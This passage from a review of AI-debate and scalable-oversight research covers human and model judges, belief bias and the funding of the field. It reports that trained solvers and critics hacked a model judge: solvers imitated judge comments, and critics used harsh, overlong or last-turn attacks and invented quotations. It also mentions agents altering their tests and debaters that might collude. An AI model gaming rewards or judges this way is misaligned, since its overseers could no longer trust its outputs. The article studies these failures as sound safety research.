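Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Arnesen and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that debate's benefit is not limited to easy questions. On both kinds of question, accuracy also rose with the debaters' skill.

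But 7 of the 9 points overall remain when the judge reads arguments from two advisers who never respond to each other. One-round debates, which allow no rebuttals, helped the judge as much as two-round debates. The researchers conclude that rebuttals had little effect on the verdicts. They think an opponent may matter more during training, because a statement without evidence looks worse next to one with evidence.

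The debaters' habits support this explanation. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the imitator. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, a barely statistically significant drop, and 98% of the material it quoted in its second statement repeated quotes from its first. Arnesen and his colleagues then showed the arguments to GPT-4o, which had not been the judge in training. The debaters that won most often with one judge also won most often with the other (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

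The study shows that training debaters modestly to win did not make the judge less accurate. It is weaker evidence about supervising a stronger system, because the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story.

### A solver and a critic

The 2026 studies dropped the hidden text and the assigned answers. Like Elasky and colleagues, most used a solver, a critic and a weaker judge, but they added training. The solver earns a reward when the judge accepts the solution, and the critic earns one when the judge rejects it, so this critic gains nothing by agreeing.

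Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as judge. The solver's answers improved. In the main run, they improved more than without a critic but less than when a program checked the answers against a key. But the critic learned to exploit the judge by condemning nearly every solution in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a version with four turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

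The solver kept improving even as the judge got worse, probably because a correct solution still had a better chance of acceptance than a wrong one, though the judge rejected most of both. The evidence is preliminary, since the main results come from a single run of each method and the researchers had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) add in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that the solver could already do most of these problems. They think this is why Wells's team weakened it by cutting its reasoning short.

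In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou of Harvard University trained models on the prover-estimator protocol, in which one side splits a claim into parts and the other assigns a probability to each. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions and used long-text questions whose answers they could check, but they report that the incentives still went wrong.

### Google DeepMind's test of reward hacking

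In August 2026, Kenton and 10 co-authors, nearly all at Google DeepMind, published a study of whether a critic prevents reward hacking. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to score well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the task. The danger is greatest in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where the reward comes from another model's judgments.

In a blog post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent that finds it can alter the tests that grade its work. If this succeeds often enough, the agent might become generally willing to cheat. They think debate contributes to safety mainly by preventing such mistakes, more than by training models on questions about honesty.

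A single model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted as both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about 66% of the mathematics problems. The solver began slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

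The researchers compared debate with two other training methods. In the RLAIF baseline, the judge saw the solution without any criticism. In the other, a program checked each final answer against the correct one, which shows roughly how well the solver could do with perfect rewards. Under debate and RLAIF, the researchers used the correct answers only for evaluation.

They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when its verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it:

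MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct solutions that the judge accepts and rejects. FP and TN are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 74 of them and 24 of the 25 wrong ones. It is right 75% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.08. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct solutions and 5 of the wrong ones is right 85% of the time and has a coefficient of 0.63.

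Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's coefficient dropped steadily. The solver learned to write comments made to look like the judge's or a critic's, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions after 30% of training and in nearly all after 60%. It also used an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

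With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was also higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Perfect rewards reached 77.3%. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of what the baseline lost:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The gain of about 2 points is small. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The 45% figure for perfect reward comes from a single run, so it could easily change if they repeated the experiment.

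They consider it more important that accuracy stayed high with debate. To stop the baseline at its peak, a developer would have to know when accuracy began to fall, which nobody would know on a task without an answer key. The comparison of peaks therefore probably understates how much debate would help in practice. Debate also took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable.

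To check for the training cycles that the 2018 paper warned about, Kenton's team matched solvers and critics from slightly different stages of training. Both improved at first and then levelled off, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

They also tried instructing the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training it did so, though it sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. It soon learned to ignore the instruction because correct answers won more often, and its performance peaked at about the same level as before. The researchers call this a relatively mild test because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal the model has acquired. Debate would also fail if both debaters preferred to fool the judge together. Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose starting debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

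### What the critic learned

In early trials, the critic began writing much longer criticisms. The judge favoured long ones, so the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers responded by limiting criticisms to 50, 100 or 150 words. They stated the limit in the critic's instructions and penalised criticisms that exceeded it. The critic could still reason privately at any length.

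The limits kept the judge reliable, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues mention this problem but don't measure it. Their runs with 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy, so a tighter limit did no visible harm on these problems. The harm should be greater for a long report or a large program, where explaining one mistake might take a page. A length limit also removes only one of the judge's weaknesses, and the researchers think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

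The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which was useful, but even with the limits it also learned to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Sometimes it wrote in capitals that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely later, because confirming a solution earned it no reward.

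Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some of this. Users will see only the solver's first answer, so a critic that lies can still do its job, like a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In 2018, OpenAI's researchers had hoped that both debaters would end up honest. The lawyer comparison also works only if the judge can tell a good objection from a bluff, and the study gives some reason to doubt this. A critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct classifications, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from. Elasky and colleagues had found that the critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, but it therefore also needs a way to convey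 what it knows to the judge.

Rebuttals helped when the judge was weakened but made no difference with the normal judge. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The baseline then collapsed sooner, and a single criticism helped less. When the solver could also answer the criticism, accuracy with the weakened judge was almost the same as with the normal judge and criticism alone. This may explain why rebuttals added so little in earlier studies with model judges, some of which were strong enough to check much of the argument themselves. However, the critic invented quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with accusations in capital letters.

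It is still unclear whether the critic has to train. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) simulated training by selecting the best of several attempts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker models as judges. On programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs, extra rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit. But improving the solver against an unchanging critic worked as well, within the margin of error, as improving both. By contrast, in preliminary DeepMind runs, described only in a brief report, fixed critics did no better than the baseline and sometimes worse. Selection can only find arguments a model already makes, so Gould's team may have missed what a critic learns over a long run. If a fixed critic is enough, the benefit comes from criticism in general, and the contest between the two debaters,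 which is central to the 2018 proposal, adds little.

### Model judges in place of people

The judges in the 2024 and 2026 training studies were all language models. The NYU judge learned from people's verdicts, but no person judged a debate between trained debaters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think companies will also use language models as judges in practice, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (pieces of text), far too much for people to judge quickly. They think people should write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

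This leaves open whether trained debaters would help or mislead a human judge. A person would probably notice a solution written as if it came from the judge, so the baseline's main trick might not work on people. But people could have other weaknesses, which a model trained against them would find. The close agreement between the NYU study's two judges doesn't help answer this, because both were OpenAI models. In the UCL study, some debaters were much more persuasive to a model judge than others, but all were about equally useful to people. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* acknowledges the same gap, since its judge and solver had similar designs and training data, while a person and a far more capable system might fail in quite different ways.

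Human and AI judges may also respond differently to debate from the start. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. It also cites a result by Voudouris and colleagues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a panel of varied judges might reduce. None of these training studies included a person on such a panel.

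Researchers could test human judges without having them supply the training rewards. They could save debaters at several stages of training against a model judge, show their debates to people, and measure whether people's accuracy rises or falls from one stage to the next. Radhakrishnan listed human judges among the next steps in 2023.

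## Judges who already hold a belief: studies of 2025 and 2026

People who judge a debate about a real question, such as one about vaccines or the climate, often have an opinion before it starts. The New York and London experiments avoided this problem by using stories the judges had not read. Irving and colleagues raised the problem in 2018, in a section headed "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?"

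In psychology, belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than by its logic. Many people accept the argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" because roses are flowers. They notice the mistake when the same argument concludes that dogs are flowers.

Debate is vulnerable to belief bias because each debate follows a single line of argument. If Alice opens with a false claim that the judge already believes, Bob's reply may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Because neither debater disputes those premises, they may never come up in the debate. Irving and colleagues also expected well-trained debaters to learn to influence a judge's bias, but this helps only if reducing a bias is easier than strengthening it.

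They suggested taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, changing the situation or the instructions, finding out which questions people judge badly, and training the judges. They cited some support from psychology. In one study, tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted the strength of a person's belief bias. In another, people scored higher on science tests when instructed to report what they knew instead of what they believed. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 tested some of these ideas in debates between AI systems.

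### COVID-19 claims

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues chose judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. Rahman works at the University of California, Los Angeles, and co-author Julian Michael led the 2023 experiment at New York University. The researchers screened 650 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies, and selected 34 whose views matched the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics.

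The judges had to say whether each of 121 claims about COVID-19 was true or false. The claims came from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles. One says that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. Someone who believes that masks work could still get this wrong. A session went as follows:

1. The judge says whether the claim is true and how confident they are, from 0 to 100.
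2. Two copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o argue for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources that the researchers have given them. The judge can question either one after each round.
3. The judge answers again, states a confidence and explains the verdict in writing.

In the consultancies, a single copy of GPT-4o argued for an assigned answer. After discarding poor-quality work, Rahman and colleagues had 448 sessions of each kind.

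| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points both for judges who already accepted the scientific consensus (mainstream judges) and for sceptics. Its larger advantage for mainstream judges in the last column comes from consultancy, where they lost 7.5 points and sceptics gained 5. The study's session counts show that the groups differed mainly when the consultant was wrong. Mainstream judges then ended up agreeing with it 71% of the time and sceptics 53%, compared with 86% and 82% when it was right. The sceptics may have been less willing to trust an AI adviser, though the study didn't test this.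 A statistical model that allowed for differences between individual judges did not confirm that debate's advantage depended on belief (p = 0.13).

Debate also protected correct answers better than consultancy did, but it did not correct more wrong ones. Among judges who were at least 70% confident at the start, 13.1% of correct answers became wrong after a debate, compared with 26.7% after consultancy. Debate corrected 33.3% of these judges' wrong answers, and consultancy corrected 41.9%. The second difference could be due to chance, but it concerns the case Irving and colleagues worried about, in which a judge is sure of something false.

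Judges had a better sense of their own reliability after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231, than after consultancy, with 0.335 (lower is better). Always answering 50% would score 0.25, so the debate judges did slightly better than that baseline and the consultancy judges did much worse.

The experiment is limited as a test of belief bias because sceptics were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream judges before any debate, so general views on COVID-19 were a poor predictor of who would misjudge a particular claim. Each of the 68 judges also assessed several claims, which gives less information than 448 separate people would.

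### Climate claims and imitation judges

The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* published at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, adds claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 10 points on COVID-19 claims and by about 4 points on climate claims, so the larger advantage may not hold for other disputed subjects.

In the second part of the study, language models replaced the human judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, gender, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each human judge and had it judge the same claims.

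| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Rahman and colleagues suggest that judges with personas could help supervise advanced models. After debates, these judges agreed with the human verdicts 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for GPT-4o without a persona. Two judges who are right 78.5% and 70.1% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. A persona made the model more accurate but did not make it judge much like the person described, so these results are no basis for predicting how people with those beliefs would respond to a debate.

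### Ten science topics

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by María Victoria Carro of the University of Buenos Aires and 16 co-authors, tied general beliefs more closely to the questions. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2026 conference. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments that the public knows little about, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules, and for each wrote a true and a false general statement and ten pairs of specific claims that follow from them.

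One general statement is that people have built aircraft that can fly faster than sound, and its opposite is that they have not managed to do so reliably. One specific question is about American policy in the 1970s. The true claim is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which limited an existing market, and the false claim is that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably pick the false claim.

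Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two claims over three rounds of up to 100 words each. Each copy had to stay consistent with the general statement behind its claim, to keep them from drifting towards the same position. In the aircraft debate, the honest side cited Concorde. The other side replied that the research had failed, adding, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

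Carro and colleagues recruited 507 participants through Prolific, and each took part in one session. The researchers first asked participants which general statement they believed, then which specific claim, and asked about a specific claim again at the end. They aimed for equal numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs, so when one group was too large, a program removed some of its members at random.

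| Condition | Right before | Right after the debate or consultancy | Right after a further discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, final question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two language models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

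The gain in the second row is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). In that condition, 19 people corrected a wrong answer and 4 abandoned a correct one, compared with 16 and 18 in consultancy. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 but did not make them more accurate.

### How strong the evidence is

Only a direct comparison between the two groups can show that debate beats consultancy; a significant gain after debate and none after consultancy is not enough. In the end, 53 of 92 judges were right after debate, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. The difference is 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to 24, so it could easily be chance. Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take roughly 500 people in each condition.

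Debate looks better when the groups are compared by how much their accuracy changed. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the debate group and fell by 2.5 in the other, a difference of 18.8 points with an interval from about 2 to 36. But the debate group began 10 points lower, at 41.3%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. If some of those people had learned nothing and guessed again, their accuracy would still have risen towards that level. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly above chance, since its interval runs from about 47% to 68%.

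Participants in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and gave a new answer before they talked to anyone. Combined with the debate group, they make 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6% after reading a debate. Of these, 58 changed from a wrong answer to a right one and 25 did the reverse, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The larger sample makes it fairly safe to say that reading these debates helped people. The comparison with consultancy remains uncertain because only 80 people had a consultant.

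Debate weakened the effect of prior belief but did not remove it. Among people with a false general belief, accuracy in the main debate condition rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. Among those with a true belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. In every condition, people with a false belief were still wrong more than half the time at the end. Carro and colleagues point out that this group had more room to improve, and that neither group's gain is significant after correction.

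In the third condition, the final question was about a different claim on the same topic. After a debate about the 1970s flight ban, for example, the judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a failed test flight. If the debate had changed the judge's general belief, it should have improved this answer too. Final accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as for people asked about the claim they had seen debated, and the researchers suggest that the benefit carries over. But 58.4% was not significantly above chance, and the difference between the two conditions could be up to about 15 points in either direction, so the data are compatible with anything from very little transfer to complete transfer.

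Some of the questions may also be faulty, since the researchers wrote them without having experts check them. In the aircraft debate, the honest side dated the American ban to 1973 and Concorde's first commercial service to 1976, which would put the ban three years before the passenger market it had supposedly limited. A careful judge could reasonably have doubted the official answer.

### Votes, confidence and discussion

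A majority vote helps only if the judges are right more than half the time and make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right this often:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8%

If three judges decide independently and each is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time, which is worse than a single judge. This is an example of the Condorcet jury theorem, which matters for judges with false beliefs because such judges tend to make the same mistakes.

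Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of the people who had read debates into 72 groups of three. Members of each group had read the same debate but never met. By majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to each judge's stated confidence, so that one judge at 90 could outvote two at 40, the groups were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after, the highest final accuracy in the human study. Both gains are significant (p = 0.028).

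Weighting by confidence corresponds loosely to the 2018 suggestion that better judges should count for more. Its advantage here is tiny, at 47 of the 72 groups (65.3%) against 45 (62.5%). Most of the improvement came from the debates, since the same people had also voted before reading them. Voting did not remove belief bias. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 86.1% of groups in which most members held a true general belief, but only 44.4% of groups in which most held a false one.

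Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. This use resembles another of the 2018 remedies. Judges who read a debate on the claim they were asked about were right about 61% of the time. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised this to 74%. A threshold of 85 raised it only to 75% and left just over a quarter of the verdicts. If debate verdicts served as a training signal, developers could drop the uncertain ones, though they would lose most of the data.

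Discussion had no such benefit. Groups of two to four people talked online for 3 to 10 minutes while a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy stayed at about 62%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In the other discussion condition, each person talked to two language models, one assigned to each answer, without being told who the others in the chat were. Accuracy rose by less than 3 points, which was not significant, and confidence rose by 5.

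### Model judges with and without beliefs

Carro and colleagues asked language models the same questions. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the larger models already answered about 85% to 93% of them correctly, probably because their training data covered the topics.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (p = 0.044) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
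| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% (p = 0.068) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (p < 0.01) |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Gemma, a small model, lost about 25 points and ended no better than chance. The title of Carro and colleagues' paper contrasts people, who correct themselves, with weaker models, which don't. The contrast is real, but starting accuracy explains it more simply than a difference in judgement does. People started near 50% and had much to learn, while the larger models already knew most of the answers and had more accuracy to lose than to gain. Even after losing 6 points, Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than the human judges.

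To give the models something to correct, the researchers instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 became more extreme after debate. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one, though neither change is significant alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. Averaged over both beliefs, GPT-4o gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, both significant.

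These instructions are a doubtful substitute for belief. They told the model to answer sincerely from an assigned point of view, but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may see a conflict between the two, and a person who has never heard of Concorde doesn't face that conflict. They also acknowledge that some of the results may show how the model follows instructions rather than how it revises beliefs.

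### Errors that judges share

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata (2026) made a theoretical case for juries in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. In a recursive debate, as in OpenAI's structured debates about physics, the judge rules only on the last and smallest claim. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, such as systematic errors.

Suppose a judge is wrong about one claim in 50, and always about the same claims. If debates ended on random claims, the judge would be right 98% of the time. But a liar who can choose how to split an argument may be able to steer every debate to a claim the judge gets wrong. Average accuracy is then a poor guide, and Voudouris and colleagues argue that researchers should test for the worst case, in which the liar can reach at least one such claim.

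A jury helps if its members have different weaknesses. If three judges are each wrong about one claim in 50, and their errors are unrelated, a majority will be wrong on only about one claim in 850, which leaves a liar far fewer claims to exploit. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the majority is wrong on one claim in 50, the same as a single judge, and adding more judges like them doesn't help.

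Results from panels of language models in the study by Carro and colleagues support the part of the argument about shared errors. Each panel had three or seven judges, a bare majority of whom held the same true or false belief. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, increasing the panel size from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's view, whether or not they were right.

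In panels of seven that mixed five models and varied their personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. Since the mixed panels varied both model and persona, it isn't clear which helped. The researchers did not test voting in mixed panels, the arrangement closest to the jury in the theoretical argument.

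The debaters in these studies defended claims that the researchers had assigned and did not train against the judges. The results therefore describe a panel's average performance, not its performance against a debater looking for its weak points. Testing a panel against judge hacking would require debaters that can choose which claims to argue about and learn from the verdicts where most of the panel is wrong.

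## Did university experiments keep the ideas alive?

AI companies probably did not lose interest in debate and amplification after OpenAI proposed them in 2018, though one account says they did and credits university experiments with keeping the ideas going. Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model through debate and published the results in August 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if it had dropped the idea.

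"Lost interest" could mean that the companies published less, researchers left, funding fell, or nobody used the methods to train real products. One of these can happen without the others. For example, the people behind debate left OpenAI, but in 2026 the company gave money to a British fund for outside alignment research, and much of the fund's research agenda was about debate.

### Who published what

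Researchers published at least a dozen papers and write-ups on debate between January and early October 2026, probably more than in any earlier year. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper from October, calls debate one of the primary approaches to scalable oversight. The rising count is weak evidence of commitment because the whole field grew, so debate's share of the field's attention could have shrunk. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* estimates that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model in 2018, and about six times as many by 2025.

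The newest trial with people came from Brown University in October 2026 and has no authors from an AI company. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether debaters can sway people through the style of their arguments.

Two language models argued over who had committed the crime in a detective story with a known solution. One accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers generated a plain version of each debate, then had a model rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four tricks: making the case longer, adding professional-sounding jargon, including logical fallacies, or steering the judge back to information introduced early on (anchoring). They left the other side's speeches unchanged. With four stories, four tricks, two sides and two versions of each, this made 64 manipulated debates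 and four plain ones.

Each of 369 participants read one debate and named the guilty suspect. The tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. For example, a debater who would win half of its debates without tricks would win about 58.6% when it used one and 41.4% when its opponent did. The four tricks had similar estimated effects, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

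The study shows that style sways judges, but it does not show that debate makes them less accurate overall, because honest and dishonest sides used the tricks equally often. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulated side and none away from it, so a debater that used such tricks at random would probably gain less. But a debater trained to win could learn which tricks work, as DeepMind's critic did with a model judge.

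The main experiments since 2018 had the following authors and judges.

| Year | Study | Method | Authors' employers | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | Debate | OpenAI | An image classifier |
| 2018 | Christiano and colleagues | Amplification | OpenAI | Nobody; a program took the person's place |
| 2018–2020 | Ought | Amplification | Ought, a nonprofit with money from Open Philanthropy | People |
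| 2019 | Barnes, Christiano and colleagues | Debate | OpenAI | People, informally |
| 2021 | Wu and colleagues | Amplification | OpenAI | People |
| 2022 | Parrish and colleagues (two studies) | Debate | New York University | People |
| 2022 | Bowman and colleagues | Chat assistant | Anthropic | People |
| 2023 | Michael and colleagues | Debate | New York University, with Bowman also at Anthropic | People |
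| 2023 | Radhakrishnan | Debate | Anthropic | A model |
| 2024 | Khan and colleagues | Debate | University College London, Anthropic, MATS, Speechmatics, Redwood Research, FAR AI | People and models |
| 2024 | Kenton, Siegel and colleagues | Debate | Google DeepMind | Models |
| 2024 | Wen and colleagues | Task splitting | Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley | People |
| 2024 | Arnesen, Rein and Michael | Debate | New York University | A model that had learned from people's verdicts |
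| 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | Debate | University of California, Los Angeles, and others | People and models |
| 2026 | Elasky and colleagues | Debate | Palaestra Research | Models |
| 2026 | Kenton and colleagues | Debate | Google DeepMind | A model |
| 2026 | Carro and colleagues | Debate | University of Buenos Aires and others, no major AI company | People and models |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | Debate | Brown University | People |

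Until 2021, nearly all of this work came from OpenAI and Ought. In 2021 and 2022, the AI companies seem to have published no experiments on debate, and the new evidence came from New York University (NYU), which reported twice that debate didn't help. The companies returned to debate in 2023, but Anthropic's trial with Claude 2 and both DeepMind studies used only language models as judges.

### Where the people went

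All three people who wrote the 2018 debate paper left OpenAI. Dario Amodei co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind. He writes in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. In 2023, he and Jonah Brown-Cohen published their theory of debates in which one side writes out all its reasoning. Brown-Cohen also co-wrote DeepMind's 2026 training study.

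In December 2023, Irving left DeepMind for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. He started there in April 2024 and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, written shortly before he left the institute in 2026, he says he had seen the move as giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he cared about belonged inside an AI company. He now calls that "a bad take". He thinks some work does go more smoothly inside a company, such as full-scale reinforcement learning or research that needs complete access to the newest models. But he also thinks company safety teams tend to choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

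The institute made debate one of its main lines of research. Its alignment team, under Benjamin Hilton, published a series of posts called the "Debate Sequence". Irving had started a team there to work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to use. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case based on debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* points out that this case needs further assumptions about how developers train and deploy a system to conclude that success in debate makes it honest.

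In June 2026, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from the institute's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment theory startup, had founded a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Irving is Resolution's research head. The nonprofit wants 40 to 80 staff within two years and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Its founders list the theory and testing of amplification and debate among the areas that excite them, but they plan to cover only some of those areas at the start. They also warn that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the safe equilibria that exist in theory.

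The founders of Resolution believe that most safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets". They know the companies well, since Irving has worked at several of them, but the claim is also part of their case for funding a new organisation.

Paul Christiano moved further from his 2018 proposals. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical fallback for alignment in case present methods fail completely. He also has a role in overseeing OpenAI's safety practices as a board member of the OpenAI Foundation. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, founded and runs Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI systems.

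OpenAI kept working on the underlying problem after these people left. In 2023, it set up a Superalignment team under Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who argued that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, the same worry that motivates debate. But according to Transformer, the team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would do the safety research itself. The team collapsed in 2024, and Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team.

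Samuel Bowman's career is the hardest to classify as university or company work. He led the NYU group that published the human debates of 2022 and 2023, and he led Anthropic's 2022 trial with a chat assistant. The 2024 study from University College London (UCL) lists Anthropic as his only affiliation. An experiment run with students by a professor who also works for an AI company is a university experiment by most definitions, but it is also some evidence that the company was interested.

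### Money

AI companies don't usually publish what they spend on particular lines of safety research, so outsiders can't tell whether their spending on debate rose or fell. Most of the published figures are for grants.

UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, the largest recent fund connected with debate. The project launched in July 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, and Anthropic was among its first backers. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and chose 60 projects.

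It is unclear how much of this went to debate. In its research agenda, UK AISI explains that many of its questions about alignment focus on scalable oversight and debate because its own teams and their collaborators had worked on those, and warns readers not to treat this as a ranking of importance. The institute highlighted three of the 60 projects, and none of them is a trial of debate:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
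- Economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* cites related work by one of them, Dirk Bergemann.
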